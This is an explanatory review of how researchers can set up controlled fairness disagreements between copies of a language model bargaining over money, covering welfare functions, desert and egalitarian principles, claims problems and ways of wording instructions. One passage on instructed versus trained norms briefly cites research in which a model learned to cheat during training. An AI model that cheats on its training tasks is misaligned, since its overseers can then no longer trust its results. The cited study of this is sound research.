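# Inducing controlled fairness-norm disagreement between language model agents through prompts and personas

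## What these experiments do and why

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, have begun to negotiate for companies. Walmart uses agents from Pactum to negotiate minor contracts with thousands of suppliers, according to Liang and Xu's *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026). When both sides of a deal use such agents, the two programs bargain with each other and may apply different standards of fairness. Some researchers want to create such disagreements deliberately to study them.

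The basic experiment needs only one model. A researcher runs two copies of it, gives each a written instruction that states a principle of fairness, and asks them to divide a sum of money by exchanging messages. Suppose the sum is $100 from a joint project, for which agent A did 70 percent of the work and agent B did 30 percent. A's instruction states the desert-based principle that shares should be proportional to contributions. B's states the egalitarian principle that shares should be equal whatever each party contributed. A asks for $70 and B for $50, which together exceed the $100 available. If neither agent changes its demand before the conversation ends, both get nothing. The researcher runs this mixed pair many times, does the same with matched pairs, whose agents share a principle, and compares how often each kind of pair reaches a deal and on what terms.

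Few published studies have exactly this form, in which two agents with different explicit principles divide one pot of money. The hospital experiment in Chaki, Gourru and Velcin's *Beyond Arrow's Impossibility* (2026) is similar. Two agents spend three rounds arguing over how to share intensive-care beds, ventilators, drugs and nursing hours among eight patients. One agent works from an ethical framework, such as egalitarianism or utilitarianism, which the software supplies by retrieving documents and adding them to the model's input. The other agent has either no framework or material that pushes it to favour certain demographic groups over clinical need, so the experiment does not set two rival principles against each other.

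The instruction usually goes in the system prompt, which is text placed before a conversation to tell the model how to behave. It may state the principle as a bare rule or describe a persona, meaning a character, role or set of values for the model to adopt, such as a union negotiator who believes in equal pay. Neither changes the model's weights, the billions of numbers set by training that its behaviour depends on. Changing those takes fine-tuning, which is further training. Buchanan and Foster (2026) note in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* that behaviour that comes from a prompt lasts only while the prompt remains in the model's input, whereas fine-tuning alters the weights that generate every choice. A principle that comes from a model's prompt is an instructed norm, and one that the model follows because of its training is a trained norm.

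### Bargaining problems and normative disagreement

The theory behind the experiment predates negotiating chatbots. Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues (2021), in *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI*, had in mind companies that train negotiating systems separately and then deploy them against each other, without first agreeing on how the systems should choose among possible deals. (Their own experiments used small learning agents in simple games, not language models.)

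Such systems face a bargaining problem, in which several agreements would leave all parties better off than no agreement, but the parties rank those agreements differently. The smallest example in the paper is a lopsided version of a classic game in which two people choose between a Bach concert and a Stravinsky concert. If both choose Bach, the first player gets 4 and the second gets 1. If both choose Stravinsky, each gets 2. If they choose differently, both get nothing. Both players therefore do better by agreeing on either concert than by disagreeing, but the first prefers Bach and the second prefers Stravinsky.

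Stastny and colleagues describe the possible principles for choosing between outcomes as welfare functions, which are formulas that turn a pair of payoffs into a single score. Someone who follows a welfare function prefers the outcome that scores highest on it.

| Outcome | First player | Second player | Sum | Smaller payoff | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both choose Bach | 4 | 1 | 5 | 1 | 4 |
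| Both choose Stravinsky | 2 | 2 | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| Fair coin decides for both | 3 | 1.5 | 4.5 | 1.5 | 4.5 |

A utilitarian adds the payoffs and picks Bach, while an egalitarian compares what the worse-off player would get and picks Stravinsky. Someone who follows the mathematician John Nash subtracts what each player would get without a deal (here zero), multiplies the two results, and prefers to toss a coin that both players can see. Each choice is defensible, but two players who follow different principles can end up at different concerts with nothing. Normative disagreement is this kind of difference over which principle should be used to choose one agreement from those that benefit everyone.

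The payoffs must be lopsided for the welfare functions to disagree. In the ordinary version of the game, one concert pays 3 and 2 and the other pays 2 and 3. A coin toss then gives each player 2.5 on average, and every impartial welfare function recommends it, where "impartial" means that swapping the players' names leaves the score unchanged. The $100 example needs unequal contributions for the same reason. If A and B had each done half the work, both principles would have given them $50 each.

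The money experiment matches the theory only loosely in two respects. First, the welfare functions in the table depend only on payoffs, whereas a desert-based principle also depends on who did the work. Such a principle is still impartial in a wider sense, because swapping the names and the work records together swaps the shares. Second, Stastny and colleagues define a norm as a way of picking an outcome, together with a rule for judging when the other party has deviated and a policy for punishing deviation. A one-line instruction to seek equal shares covers only the way of picking an outcome, so the model has to fill in the rule and the policy.

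### Principles, interests and facts

Two bargainers can make incompatible demands without disagreeing about fairness. Suppose A and B both accept that shares should follow contributions. A may still ask for $85 simply because it wants more money, which is a clash of interests. Or A may believe that it did 70 percent of the work while B believes that they each did half. A then asks for $70 and B for $50, as in the opening example, but timesheets would settle the dispute.

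*Cooperative Artificial Intelligence* (Baumann, 2022), a thesis on social dilemmas between learning agents, distinguishes incompatible beliefs from different notions of fairness because disagreement about fairness can prevent a deal even when everyone's payoffs are completely transparent.

A researcher can remove the factual dispute by giving both copies the same record of who did what. Interests are harder to remove, because in the opening example each agent's principle is also the one that pays it more. Swapping the two instructions gives each agent the principle that pays it less, so self-interest no longer explains either demand. A, the larger contributor, now argues for equal shares and asks for $50, while B argues for proportional shares and asks for $30. They disagree about fairness as completely as before, but their demands leave $20 unclaimed.

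Stastny and colleagues describe a game at the opposite extreme, where the two possible agreements have payoffs of (15, 10) and (1, 11). The second player gets only one more point from (1, 11), and no impartial welfare function ranks it higher, so a player who insists on it is acting out of self-interest rather than on a fairness principle.

### Why create the disagreement

A researcher could instead look for existing disagreement by having one company's model bargain with another's, but such models differ in almost every way. Liang and Xu ran 9,840 negotiations over a supply contract, with nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba as buyers and sellers. When a model bargained against itself, the buyer took on average 40 percent of the gains with OpenAI's models, 50 percent with Google's and 70 percent with Alibaba's Qwen.

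Three different conceptions of a fair split are only one possible explanation for those figures. Skill could be another, since the weakest tier of models accepted contracts that lost one side money in 19.2 percent of cases and the strongest tier never did. When the companies' best models met each other, reversing which one sold moved the split by 7 to 18 percentage points, roughly as much as reversing the roles of a stronger and a weaker OpenAI model. Style of talk also matters. When the models exchanged only numerical offers, the buyer's share for GPT-5-mini rose from 41.9 to 51.3 percent. Liang and Xu caution that the shares describe behaviour under their particular prompts, not a built-in bargaining bias.

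Models also differ in their attitudes to risk. Buchanan and Foster estimated the risk aversion of twelve models from their choices between investment portfolios, and the highest estimate was nearly four times the lowest. If these differences carry over to bargaining, a cautious agent might accept a poor split to avoid getting nothing. *The Automated but Risky Game* (2025), a study of simulated consumer sales, found large gaps in negotiating strength between models.

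Fairness habits differ somewhat between models. *Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard* (2026) reports that two agents asked for identical amounts of a shared resource in 15.9 percent of rounds with Anthropic's Sonnet 4.5 and 10.7 percent with GPT-5 Mini. The gap is modest, and the researchers interpret the equal splits as a shortcut that lets the agents avoid finding out what the other side needs. If a Sonnet agent and a GPT agent fail to agree, then, a difference in norms is one of many possible causes.

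Two copies of one model share their skill, style, training and attitude to risk. This is useful for the fairness experiment because the two sides then differ only in their instructions and in each agent's seat, its position in the task. But copies can be too alike. In *Persistent Partners Raise Prices Among Learning Agents* (2026), four copies of the small model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct set prices in a simulated market, and they played identically until the researchers added some randomness to each choice. In the fairness experiment, the researcher has to create the disagreement through instructions, because without them both copies would tend towards the same default norm, the principle a model follows when no prompt assigns one. A result from two copies of Qwen may not hold for two copies of Claude, so a careful study repeats the whole comparison within several models.

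Researchers already wanted tests of this kind when language models were much weaker. Chan, Riché and Clifton (2023) argued in *Towards the Scalable Evaluation of Cooperativeness in Language Models* that if societies are going to delegate resources and decisions to language models, they need ways to evaluate how the models handle cooperation problems before deploying them. They wanted to know the exact structure of every test scenario, because an act that is sensible in a repeated game can be foolish in a single round.

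Writing stories that fit a particular game turned out to be hard. Researchers rejected 34 of 80 human-written stories meant to describe a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side gains by betraying the other but both do worse if both betray than if neither does. For stories that a model wrote, they hired people to check the structure, then rechecked a sample of 20 prisoner's dilemmas and disagreed with the checkers on 85 percent of them. Dividing a stated sum between parties with stated contributions avoids much of this difficulty, because the experimenter sets the numbers directly.

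Chan and colleagues also tried four personas on models of the GPT-3 family. Telling the largest model to act as a game theorist significantly reduced its offers of equal shares, while telling it to be altruistic, wise, or tough but fair made no significant difference. These models are obsolete, but the results suggest that an instruction may change nothing if it matches what a model does by default.

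### Instructions and payments

Experimental economists have long had a similar problem, because they can't observe people's preferences directly. Vernon Smith set out the standard answer in *Experimental economics: Induced value theory* (1976), which is to use money to give subjects known preferences. If an experimenter promises a subject $5 for every token they bring back, the subject has a reason to value each token at $5, whatever they otherwise think of tokens. The experimenter then knows what each trader in a laboratory market wants, and can compare what the traders do with what theory predicts.

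A fairness instruction has the same purpose as a payment schedule for human subjects, because it replaces an unknown disposition with a known one. But the instruction gives the model no incentive to follow it. A human subject who ignores the payment schedule earns less money, whereas a model that drops its principle halfway through a conversation loses nothing, because the dollars in its prompt are fictional.

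Paying subjects also leaves them to work out how to behave, so their behaviour is a finding. Telling an agent to insist on equal shares, however, comes close to prescribing the behaviour under study, so its refusal of a 70–30 split may show little more than that the model follows instructions. Results that no instruction mentions are more informative, such as whether the two agents find a compromise or argue until time runs out.

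Instructions can still have strong effects. Liang and Xu's prompts gave each agent a patience level, a number for how much of its value a deal keeps with each round of delay. Patience accounted for 90 percent of the variation in the split that their main factors explained. The model's capability, the buyer's private information and the choice of who made the first offer accounted for the other 10 percent. This result is encouraging for the fairness experiment, but it is limited evidence because a number in a payoff formula is probably easier to act on than a moral principle.

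### Control and performance

The method lets the researcher control the disagreement, but the agents may only be performing it. The AI company Anthropic's *persona selection model* post illustrates this worry by contrasting a child who learns to bully with one who learns to play a bully in a school play. The comparison there is about training. Anthropic found that a model that learned to cheat did not become more broadly malicious if the trainers had explicitly asked for the cheating.

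A negotiating agent that argues for proportional shares because its system prompt tells it to might give up that position under light pressure, and the experiment would then understate how much trouble conflicting norms cause. The agent might also be too stubborn, as people often are when told to play someone stubborn, and reject deals that an agent with a trained norm would accept. The experiment would then overstate the trouble.

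The contrast between prompted and trained fairness norms may be less sharp than it looks. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) argue in *The Persona Selection Model* that a language model learns to simulate many characters during its initial training on text, and that later training brings out and refines one of them, the assistant that users talk to. If that is right, a model's everyday fairness habits also belong to a character, and assigning a different principle in a system prompt varies something the model already does. But the assistant character comes from extensive training, while a prompted egalitarian comes from a few sentences of instruction. The more this difference affects bargaining, the less the results apply to the case that concerned Stastny and colleagues, in which separately trained systems disagree without being prompted to.

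## Choosing principles and a task on which they disagree

Suppose A and B earn $100 together, with A bringing in $80 and B $20. To create a controlled disagreement between two agents over how to split the money, a researcher needs principles exact enough to turn the record of contributions into dollar amounts. Otherwise nobody can tell whether an agent followed its principle.

The table below gives A's share under five common principles, with B getting the rest. X is the total, c is what each party contributed and n is what each party needs. The last two principles depend on how much good the money does, so u(x) is the value of x dollars to the recipient. For illustration, A needs $50, B needs $75, and a dollar does B twice as much good as it does A.

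| Principle | A's share | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | X / 2 | $50 |
| Proportional to contribution | X · c_A / (c_A + c_B) | $80 |
| Proportional to need | X · n_A / (n_A + n_B) | $40 |
| Largest total | the x that maximises u_A(x) + u_B(X − x) | $0 |
| Best for the worst-off | the x that maximises the smaller of u_A(x) and u_B(X − x) | $66.67 |

Under the need principle, each party gets 80 percent of what it needs. Chaki and colleagues measure need similarly in their hospital experiment, as the fraction of a patient's clinical requirements that an allocation meets. Maximizing total value gives everything to B because each dollar is worth more to B. The worst-off principle divides the money so that the two shares are worth the same to their owners.

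Most money tasks leave out needs and treat a dollar as equally valuable to both agents. Every division of the $100 then has the same total value, so all are equally good under the largest-total principle, and the worst-off principle leads to equal shares. The only remaining disagreement is between equal shares and shares by contribution, which makes them the obvious pair for a simple experiment.

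An instruction to follow the egalitarian principle should also require the agent to distribute the whole sum. Chaki and colleagues define the principle as minimising the Gini coefficient, an index of inequality that is zero when everyone has the same amount, so $1 each is as good as $50 each. *The Pluralism of Fairness Ideals* (Cappelen, Hole and colleagues, 2007) avoids this problem by considering only principles that distribute the whole sum.

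### Several kinds of desert

The principle "shares in proportion to contribution" does not specify what counts as a contribution. To study this question, Cappelen and colleagues gave 96 first-year students at a Norwegian business school 300 kroner each, about $50, and let them invest 0, 100 or 200 kroner in each of two games. They randomly assigned each student a rate of return that either doubled or quadrupled the student's investments. They then paired the students and asked each to propose how to divide what the pair had produced. They implemented one of the two proposals at random, and the other student could not refuse it.

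Suppose one student invests 200 kroner and quadruples it, while the other invests 100 and doubles it. They produce 800 and 200 kroner, the same proportions as A and B. A strict egalitarian gives the first student 500. A libertarian, in the paper's terms, lets people keep what they produced, so the first student gets 800. A liberal egalitarian holds people responsible for their choices but not their luck, so he divides the total in proportion to investment and gives the first student 667. The libertarian and liberal egalitarian principles both reward desert, but the first student's share differs by 133 kroner between them.

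Cappelen and colleagues estimated that 43.5 percent of the students were strict egalitarians, 38.1 percent liberal egalitarians and 18.4 percent libertarians, with standard errors of 7 to 9 percentage points. So real people hold both sides of the disagreement, at least among Norwegian business students. But about two thirds of the students who cared about contributions wanted to reward the investment rather than the output.

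These shares come from a statistical model, because the students' offers reflected both fairness and self-interest. The average offer was 27 percent of the total, and 31 percent of offers left the other student with nothing. Average offers also can't show which principle a person holds. Under the libertarian principle, the student who produced 800 should offer 200 and the other should offer 800, which averages 500, the same as under equal shares. The researchers therefore had to look at how offers changed with investments and returns. An experimenter who assigns principles to language models doesn't have to estimate them, but averaging can still hide the differences between them, because the mean demand across the two seats in a matched pair is $50 whichever principle the agents follow.

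Luhan, Poulsen and Roos (2019), in *Money or morality*, distinguish more types of contribution. Their 72 students earned money from brainteasers (talent), counting digits on a screen (effort) and a coin toss (luck), then bargained in pairs over the joint earnings. The researchers compare four principles. Under each, people keep all the income they are responsible for and split the rest equally. Suppose A's $80 comes from effort ($40), talent ($30) and luck ($10), and B's $20 comes from effort ($10) and talent ($10).

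| Principle | Each party keeps its income from | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Egalitarian | no source | $50 | $50 |
| Choice egalitarian | effort | $65 | $35 |
| Meritocratic | effort and talent | $75 | $25 |
| Libertarian | effort, talent and luck | $80 | $20 |

Even "reward effort" can be read in two ways. A earned $40 of the $50 that came from effort, so dividing the whole sum in proportion to effort would give A $80, not $65. Luhan and colleagues offered students both versions of the effort and talent principles in a questionnaire, and the students almost never chose the proportional ones. An agent told to reward effort could defend either figure, so the researcher couldn't score its answer. The simplest remedy is to use a task with only one kind of contribution and an instruction that states the arithmetic.

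### Four pairings

In the rest of this example, the record shows only that A contributed $80 and B contributed $20, and the desert-based principle divides the money 80/20. With two principles and two seats, there are four pairings.

| A's principle | B's principle | A claims | B claims | Sum of claims | Compared with $100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Desert-based | Desert-based | $80 | $20 | $100 | fits exactly |
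| Egalitarian | Egalitarian | $50 | $50 | $100 | fits exactly |
| Desert-based | Egalitarian | $80 | $50 | $130 | $30 too much |
| Egalitarian | Desert-based | $50 | $20 | $70 | $30 unclaimed |

Both mixed pairs contain the same two principles, but the agents' demands are incompatible only when A follows the desert principle. As in the 70/30 example, self-interest could explain those demands just as well. Swapping the principles rules out that explanation but also removes the conflict. A researcher therefore needs the first arrangement to create a conflict and the swapped one to show that the agents will follow their principles even when doing so gives them a smaller share.

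Birkeland and Tungodden (2013), in *Fairness motivation in bargaining*, drew up a similar table for people, with three principles and nine pairings. They sorted the pairings by whether the shares the two parties consider fair for themselves add up to more than the whole, exactly the whole or less. They set aside the pairings that add up to less, because people tend to judge fairness in their own favour and so two parties would rarely both claim too little.

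Luhan and colleagues' bargaining data support that view. Among offers that fitted only one of the study's four principles, students who had contributed less than their partner made egalitarian offers 44 percent of the time and libertarian ones 15 percent. For students who had contributed more, the figures were 9 and 49 percent. Yet none of the students had answered as an egalitarian in a questionnaire about two hypothetical people before the experiment. Cappelen and colleagues found much less opportunism. Their students asked for 73 percent of the total when the principles disagreed and 71 percent when the principles all implied equal shares, not a significant difference. One possible reason is that Cappelen's students imposed a division, whereas Luhan's had to argue for one and could leave it to their partner to object.

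If people choose principles that favor their own position, the pair that leaves $30 unclaimed will be rare in any human sample. With language models, the researcher can create as many of these pairs as needed by swapping the two instructions. This is an advantage of the method, provided that the models follow instructions that cost them money.

### How large the conflict has to be

Demands that exceed the sum by $30 don't make a deal impossible. Birkeland and Tungodden show when they would, using a formula for how satisfied a party is with a share x when it considers s fair:

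u(x) = x − β(x − s)²

Here x and s are fractions of the whole, and β is the weight that the party puts on fairness. When β is zero, the party cares only about money. The party gets zero satisfaction if there is no deal, so it rejects any share for which u(x) is negative. As β grows, the smallest acceptable share rises towards the fair share. If the two fair shares add up to more than the whole, then for large enough β the two smallest acceptable shares do too, and no division is acceptable to both parties.

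With β at 8, a desert-based A would accept as little as $54 of the $100 and an egalitarian B as little as $30.50, so both would accept any deal that gives A between $54 and $69.50. Birkeland and Tungodden cite two studies of human subjects whose average values of β work out to 6.0 and 7.7. Both parties would need a β of about 22 for the 80/20 example to rule out every deal. Making contributions more unequal shrinks the range of acceptable deals, but even a 95/5 record leaves a narrow one when β is 8.

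Two desert-based principles can conflict more sharply than desert and equality do. In Birkeland and Tungodden's example, one person makes four times as many units as the other, but the other's units sell for twelve times the price. The first thinks the number of units should count and claims 80 percent. The second thinks market value should count and claims 75 percent. Their claims add up to 155 percent of the total, and no deal is possible when β is 8.

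Nobody knows what β an instructed model has, or whether the formula describes models at all. But the formula is a reason not to read too much into a high rate of agreement on the 80/20 task, because two agents could hold their principles about as firmly as the average human subject and still find a deal. To see how agents behave when no acceptable deal exists, the researcher needs instructions that make them hold their principles very firmly, or a task that creates a larger conflict.

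### Tasks that hide the disagreement

Some tasks can't reveal a disagreement because one allocation is best under every principle. Chaki and colleagues give a formal condition for avoiding such tasks. Each principle has a formula that scores every possible allocation, and the task is non-degenerate if no single allocation maximises all the formulas, W₁ to W_M. When a task fails this condition, agents with different principles can all propose the same allocation. The researcher then can't tell how they handle conflicting norms, or even whether they read their instructions.

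Chaki and colleagues illustrate a failure with a cake for five people who differ only in how hungry they are. They argue that someone who wants the largest total benefit, someone who wants equality and someone who cares about the worst-off would all give the hungriest person the largest piece, the next hungriest the second largest, and so on. The task then amounts to sorting people by hunger. (This assumes that the egalitarian wants to equalise hunger, since one who wanted equal slices would cut five equal slices.)

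Their repaired version has six people who respond to cake differently:

- Alex enjoys each additional slice more than the last.
- Blair enjoys each additional slice less.
- Casey has a mild enjoyment that grows steadily with the size of the piece.
- Dev is diabetic, and more than a small portion does harm.
- Eli doesn't like cake but values being included, so any piece at all will do.
- Fran gets nothing from a piece below a certain size.

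The two principles lead to different divisions of the cake, but the published proof of this contains an error. It relies on the total being largest when Alex gets the whole cake and Eli gets nothing, whereas the worst-off principle requires giving Eli some. By the paper's own formulas, a crumb gives Eli a fixed benefit and takes almost nothing from Alex, so giving Alex everything does not produce the largest total. The principles still disagree because any piece does more good for Blair than for Casey. Maximizing the total therefore leaves Casey with nothing, which the worst-off principle rules out.

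The condition applies to a whole set of principles, so a task can meet it even if two of the principles agree. Suppose a researcher considers equal shares, the worst-off principle and shares by contribution for the $100 task. No division is best under all three, so the task meets the condition. But an agent that follows equal shares and one that follows the worst-off principle would both propose $50 each. The researcher therefore has to check the condition for the two principles that the agents will hold.

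Cappelen and colleagues' experiment shows how often principles coincide when subjects' choices determine the task. Their data cover 190 decisions about how to divide a sum:

| Investments | Rates of return | Decisions | Which principles agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same | Same | 44 | all three |
| Different | Same | 50 | liberal egalitarian and libertarian |
| Same | Different | 54 | strict egalitarian and liberal egalitarian |
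| Different | Different | 42 | usually none |

Even in the last row, if one student quadruples 100 kroner and the other doubles 200, each has produced 400, so the libertarian and the strict egalitarian both recommend equal shares. Researchers setting contributions for language models can leave out such cases or keep a few as controls in which a mixed pair should agree.

The way a researcher measures benefit also affects how much the principles disagree. In the hospital experiment, Chaki and colleagues count a patient's need for a resource as met if the patient receives any of it, so one hour of nursing counts as much as forty. Nursing hours and drugs are then no longer scarce, because giving everyone a little meets every need. In the paper's sample case, there are also enough ventilators and surgery slots for every patient who needs them. The only conflict is over intensive-care beds, because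 five patients need one and there are only three. The principles can still disagree about who gets the beds, but this leaves much less room for disagreement than the long list of scarce resources suggests.

### Claims that no longer fit the sum

Economists have studied a problem closely related to the $100 task since the 1980s. *Integrating Proportionality and Egalitarianism in Claims Problems* (Bandyopadhyay, Ertemel and colleagues, 2026) defines a claims problem as a sum of money and a set of claims that total more than that sum. A bankrupt firm's creditors face this problem. Suppose A and B claim $80 and $20, but only $60 is left to divide.

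| Rule | What each party gets | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional | the same fraction of its claim | $48 | $12 |
| Equal awards | the same amount | $30 | $30 |
| Constrained equal awards | the same amount, but never more than its claim | $40 | $20 |
| Constrained equal losses | its claim minus the same loss, but never less than zero | $60 | $0 |

Bandyopadhyay and colleagues describe the proportional rule as merit-based and constrained equal awards as egalitarian, but the two rules don't disagree on the original $100. The claims of $80 and $20 add up to exactly that amount, and Zumer, Segal-Halevi and Sarne (2026) point out in *Bankruptcy Rules for Strategic Agents* that the standard rules all pay claims in full when there is enough money. An agent following constrained equal awards would therefore propose $80 for A and $20 for B, just like a desert-based agent. The egalitarian agent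 in the four pairings must instead follow plain equal awards, which can give B more than it contributed.

Claims problems also let researchers vary how far apart two principles are. Bandyopadhyay and colleagues propose a family of compromise rules that first pay everyone a fixed minimum, or their whole claim if that is smaller, and then divide the rest in proportion to the unpaid part of each claim. With $60 to divide and a minimum of $10, A gets $45 and B gets $15. A minimum of zero gives the proportional rule, and a minimum of $40 gives constrained equal awards. By assigning two agents different minimums, a researcher could increase the disagreement in small steps and see when deals begin to fail.

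Gächter and Riedl (2003), in *Moral Property Rights in Bargaining with Infeasible Claims*, had 90 students in Vienna negotiate over a claims problem in pairs. They told each pair to imagine that they headed the two departments of a firm, which had 2,490 points for their salaries. The student who did better on a 16-question general knowledge quiz earned a claim to 1,660 points, and the other earned a claim to 830. The pair then rolled dice. With a probability of 1 in 12, the firm paid both claims. Otherwise, the budget shrank to 2,050 points and the two had to agree on how to divide it.

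The two students had 15 minutes to exchange proposals by computer, with messages attached. If they failed to agree, both earned only a fee for attending. Winning the quiz gave a student no extra power in these talks, since either student could block a deal. Before the talks, each student stated privately what a neutral arbitrator would consider fair.

In similar earlier experiments without prior claims, almost all agreements were equal splits. Here the old claims strongly influenced what the students considered fair, even though the firm no longer honoured them, and quiz losers felt obliged to accept less than half. Agreements closely followed the students' views of fairness. When the students in a pair disagreed about what was fair, the talks took longer and were more likely to run up to the deadline.

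Much of this design would suit two copies of a language model. The agents have equal power and differ only in what they are recorded as having earned, and the private question measures each agent's view before any argument has influenced it. The story about a firm may be less suitable. Gächter and Riedl added it because many students in pilot sessions found the task too artificial without a context. For a model, mentions of salaries and performance might suggest norms that compete with the instruction.

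The smaller budget also makes the wording of the desert-based principle more important. If the principle means shares in proportion to the quiz claims, the winner should get 1,367 points and the loser 683. If it means that people should get what they earned, the winner can insist on 1,660 and the loser on 830, which together is 440 points more than the firm has. Two agents with identical instructions would then make incompatible demands, and a matched pair could fail because of a conflict that the researcher expects only in mixed pairs.

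## Ways of instructing an agent to hold a principle

A researcher who wants A to argue for $80 and B for $50 has to put the two principles into words. Published studies have done this with anything from a single sentence to long passages of philosophy. The table illustrates six kinds of instruction using the desert-based side of the 80/20 division.

| Instruction | Example | Fixes | Leaves to the model | May bring in unasked |
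|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-sentence preference | "You only care about rewarding contributions." | The general aim | The arithmetic | An extreme reading |
| Named doctrine | "You are a libertarian." | A school of thought | Which version of it to follow | Politics |
| Rule with a formula | "A's share is the total times A's contribution, divided by the sum of both contributions." | The exact shares | How firmly to insist on them | The manner of a textbook |
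| Character with a biography | "You are Maria, a sales manager who has worked on commission for 20 years." | A point of view | The principle itself | Tone, toughness, nationality |
| Retrieved texts | Passages by a libertarian philosopher | Arguments and vocabulary | How they apply to $100 | Rival doctrines |
| Weight on the other's payoff | "You value the other party's dollars half as much as your own." | Generosity | Everything about contributions | Hard bargaining, broken promises |

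A longer instruction isn't necessarily more exact. Only the formula leads to $80 without any interpretation, and it takes one sentence.

### One-sentence preferences

*Large Language Models as Simulated Economic Agents* (Horton, 2023) provided the early template for this method. Horton gave GPT-3 simple allocation games that the economists Gary Charness and Matthew Rabin had designed for people. GPT-3 played person B, who chooses between two ways of paying A and B while A has no say. In one game, B can choose 400 for each of them, or 750 for A and 400 for B.

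Before each game, Horton inserted one of three sentences: "You only care about fairness between players", "You only care about the total payoff of both players" or "You only care about your own payoff". The strongest GPT-3 model changed its choices to match:

- With the total-payoff sentence, it always chose the larger total. It did the same with no sentence at all.
- With the own-payoff sentence, it chose whatever paid B more. When B's payoff was the same either way, it chose the option that gave A more.
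- With the fairness sentence, it chose the smaller gap between the players in every game but one. In that game, equality meant that both got nothing, and the model preferred 800 for A and 200 for B.

Three weaker GPT-3 models made the same choices regardless of which sentence they received. Newer models have long since replaced all of these, but many later experiments use the same method. Horton compares this method to giving a human subject a card that states the cost of producing a widget, which is how experimenters apply Smith's idea of induced value.

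The model treated "fairness" as equality, the obvious reading because nobody in these games had earned anything. In the 80/20 division, the same sentence could support $50 or $80, so it wouldn't create a controlled disagreement. Framing can also change a model's choices even after it has been given a short statement of belief. In another of Horton's experiments, 100 simulated people with assigned views on road safety divided a budget between cars and highways. One of the four possible splits had no supporters when the wording was neutral, but it became the most popular choice when Horton described it as the existing policy.

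In *Social Contract AI*, Fränken, Kwok and colleagues (2023) assigned principles to agents, all copies of an early GPT-4, that played the ultimatum game against each other. In this game, one player proposes how to split a sum and the other accepts or rejects the offer, with both getting nothing if it is rejected. The instructions were as short as "be selfish when making offers". The researchers wanted to know whether an AI assistant could work out a group's norm by watching its members play, so they needed members whose norm they already knew.

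The selfish agents offered 0 percent and the altruistic agents 100 percent. The researchers had given a 9:1 split as an example of a selfish offer, and a proposer who wanted money would offer something, because a player offered nothing has no reason to accept. The agents seem to have acted out the word "selfish" instead of pursuing their own interest. The instruction "Be selfish" doesn't specify a degree of selfishness, and the model chose the extreme.

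The scope of a short instruction can be just as uncertain. In Fränken and colleagues' study, the assistant wrote itself a selfish policy after watching games played for dollars. When the next game involved grams of medicine, its offers moved strongly towards the altruistic policy it had started with. An instruction for the 80/20 task should therefore specify what is being divided.

One sentence can also contain two principles. *Interpreting and Steering LLM Agents for Social Simulations* (2026) gives players who respond to offers in the ultimatum game a single persona focused on both altruism and fairness. If the proposer offers such a player 10 tokens out of 100, altruism is a reason to accept, because that lets the proposer keep 90, while fairness is a reason to refuse. Whether the agent accepts or refuses, the researcher can't tell which principle it followed.

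### Doctrines, formulas and characters

Naming a doctrine is a convenient way to instruct an agent because models are trained on a great deal of text about egalitarians and libertarians, but the names don't have one agreed meaning. In Cappelen and colleagues' experiment, a libertarian lets people keep what they produced. In their hospital experiment, Chaki and colleagues score a libertarian agent's allocations by how little patients differ in the share of their needs that is met. Their appendix describes the same formula as the main measure for egalitarianism. If researchers can attach one formula to two opposing doctrines, a model given only the name could plausibly do so too.

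Names also carry political associations. Horton asked simulated socialists, moderates, libertarians and others to judge a shop that raises the price of snow shovels after a storm. In a later, expanded version of the paper, socialists rated the price rises 1.44 points lower than moderates did on a four-point scale, and libertarians rated them 0.86 points higher. When the researchers translated the prompts, the gap between socialists and moderates shrank to 0.60 points, and liberals' ratings went from 0.73 points below those of moderates to 0.12 points above. The prompt "You are a libertarian" can therefore introduce opinions about prices that are irrelevant to dividing $100, and those opinions may change with the language of the prompt.

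A formula avoids these problems. "A's share is X · c_A / (c_A + c_B)" gives $80 in any language, provided that the record contains only one kind of contribution. But the formula doesn't specify how the agent should respond to someone with a different formula, so the agent may treat B's request for $50 as a miscalculation and correct it instead of discussing fairness. A prompt full of subscripts also looks much like an exam question, and Horton advises against textbook framing because models may then repeat what they have read about an experiment.

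A character biography can supply many details without ever stating the principle. In Faulkner, Deshpande and colleagues (2026), *Evaluating Cooperation in LLM Social Groups through Elected Leadership*, each agent is a named fisherman who shares a lake with others and accumulates dated memories, ten of which the software inserts into the prompt. A leader called Julia remembers that the community agreed on a limit of 5 tons of fish per person. This egalitarian rule comes from earlier conversations, not from the researchers' description of her values. The instructions for writing a leader's programme also mention fish being "distributed fairly", which could push every leader towards equal quotas.

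Even a detail about ability can change an agent's economic decisions. The expanded version of Horton's paper reports an experiment in which models said how much various chances of winning or losing $50 were worth to them. The stronger models usually gave the expected value, but when told they were "very bad at math", they made the errors that people typically make with small and large probabilities. An agent playing a union negotiator with little schooling might therefore get the percentages wrong, and might also bargain hard because union negotiators in books and films do. If the researcher makes her Swedish, whatever the model associates with Swedes and equality may also affect her decisions. A biography can make a conversation more lifelike, but the researcher then has to give both agents the same one and vary only the principle.

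### Passages of philosophy

Chaki and colleagues have their agent draw on philosophy books, such as John Stuart Mill's *Utilitarianism* for the utilitarian framework, Robert Nozick's *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* for libertarianism and Ronald Dworkin's *Sovereign Virtue* for egalitarianism. The software cuts the books into passages of 512 tokens (words or pieces of words). In each round of the debate, it searches for the five passages most relevant to the discussion and puts them at the start of the agent's system prompt. The agent gets up to 2,560 tokens of philosophy, or nearly 2,000 words, before it proposes how to share out the beds and ventilators.

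A book gives the agent good arguments to use in a debate but states a rule poorly. Dworkin's egalitarianism holds people responsible for their own choices, so someone who earns more by working harder may keep more. That is closer to the view of Cappelen and colleagues' liberal egalitarians than to equal shares regardless of contribution. Depending on which chapter of *Sovereign Virtue* it reads, an agent meant to defend equal shares could argue for the other side in the 80/20 division.

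The search can also drift from the assigned doctrine. Chaki and colleagues print the search terms from one debate in which the agent was assigned utilitarianism. The terms include "equitable resource allocation" in the first round, "disadvantage" and "justice" in the second, and "relational care" and "worst-off protection" in the third. These belong to rival agents' doctrines, and none of the terms refers to total benefit. Because the passages change every round, so does the agent's instruction, and the researcher no longer knows exactly which principle the agent has been given. The agents often failed to score best on their own doctrine's measure, although drifting searches are only one possible reason.

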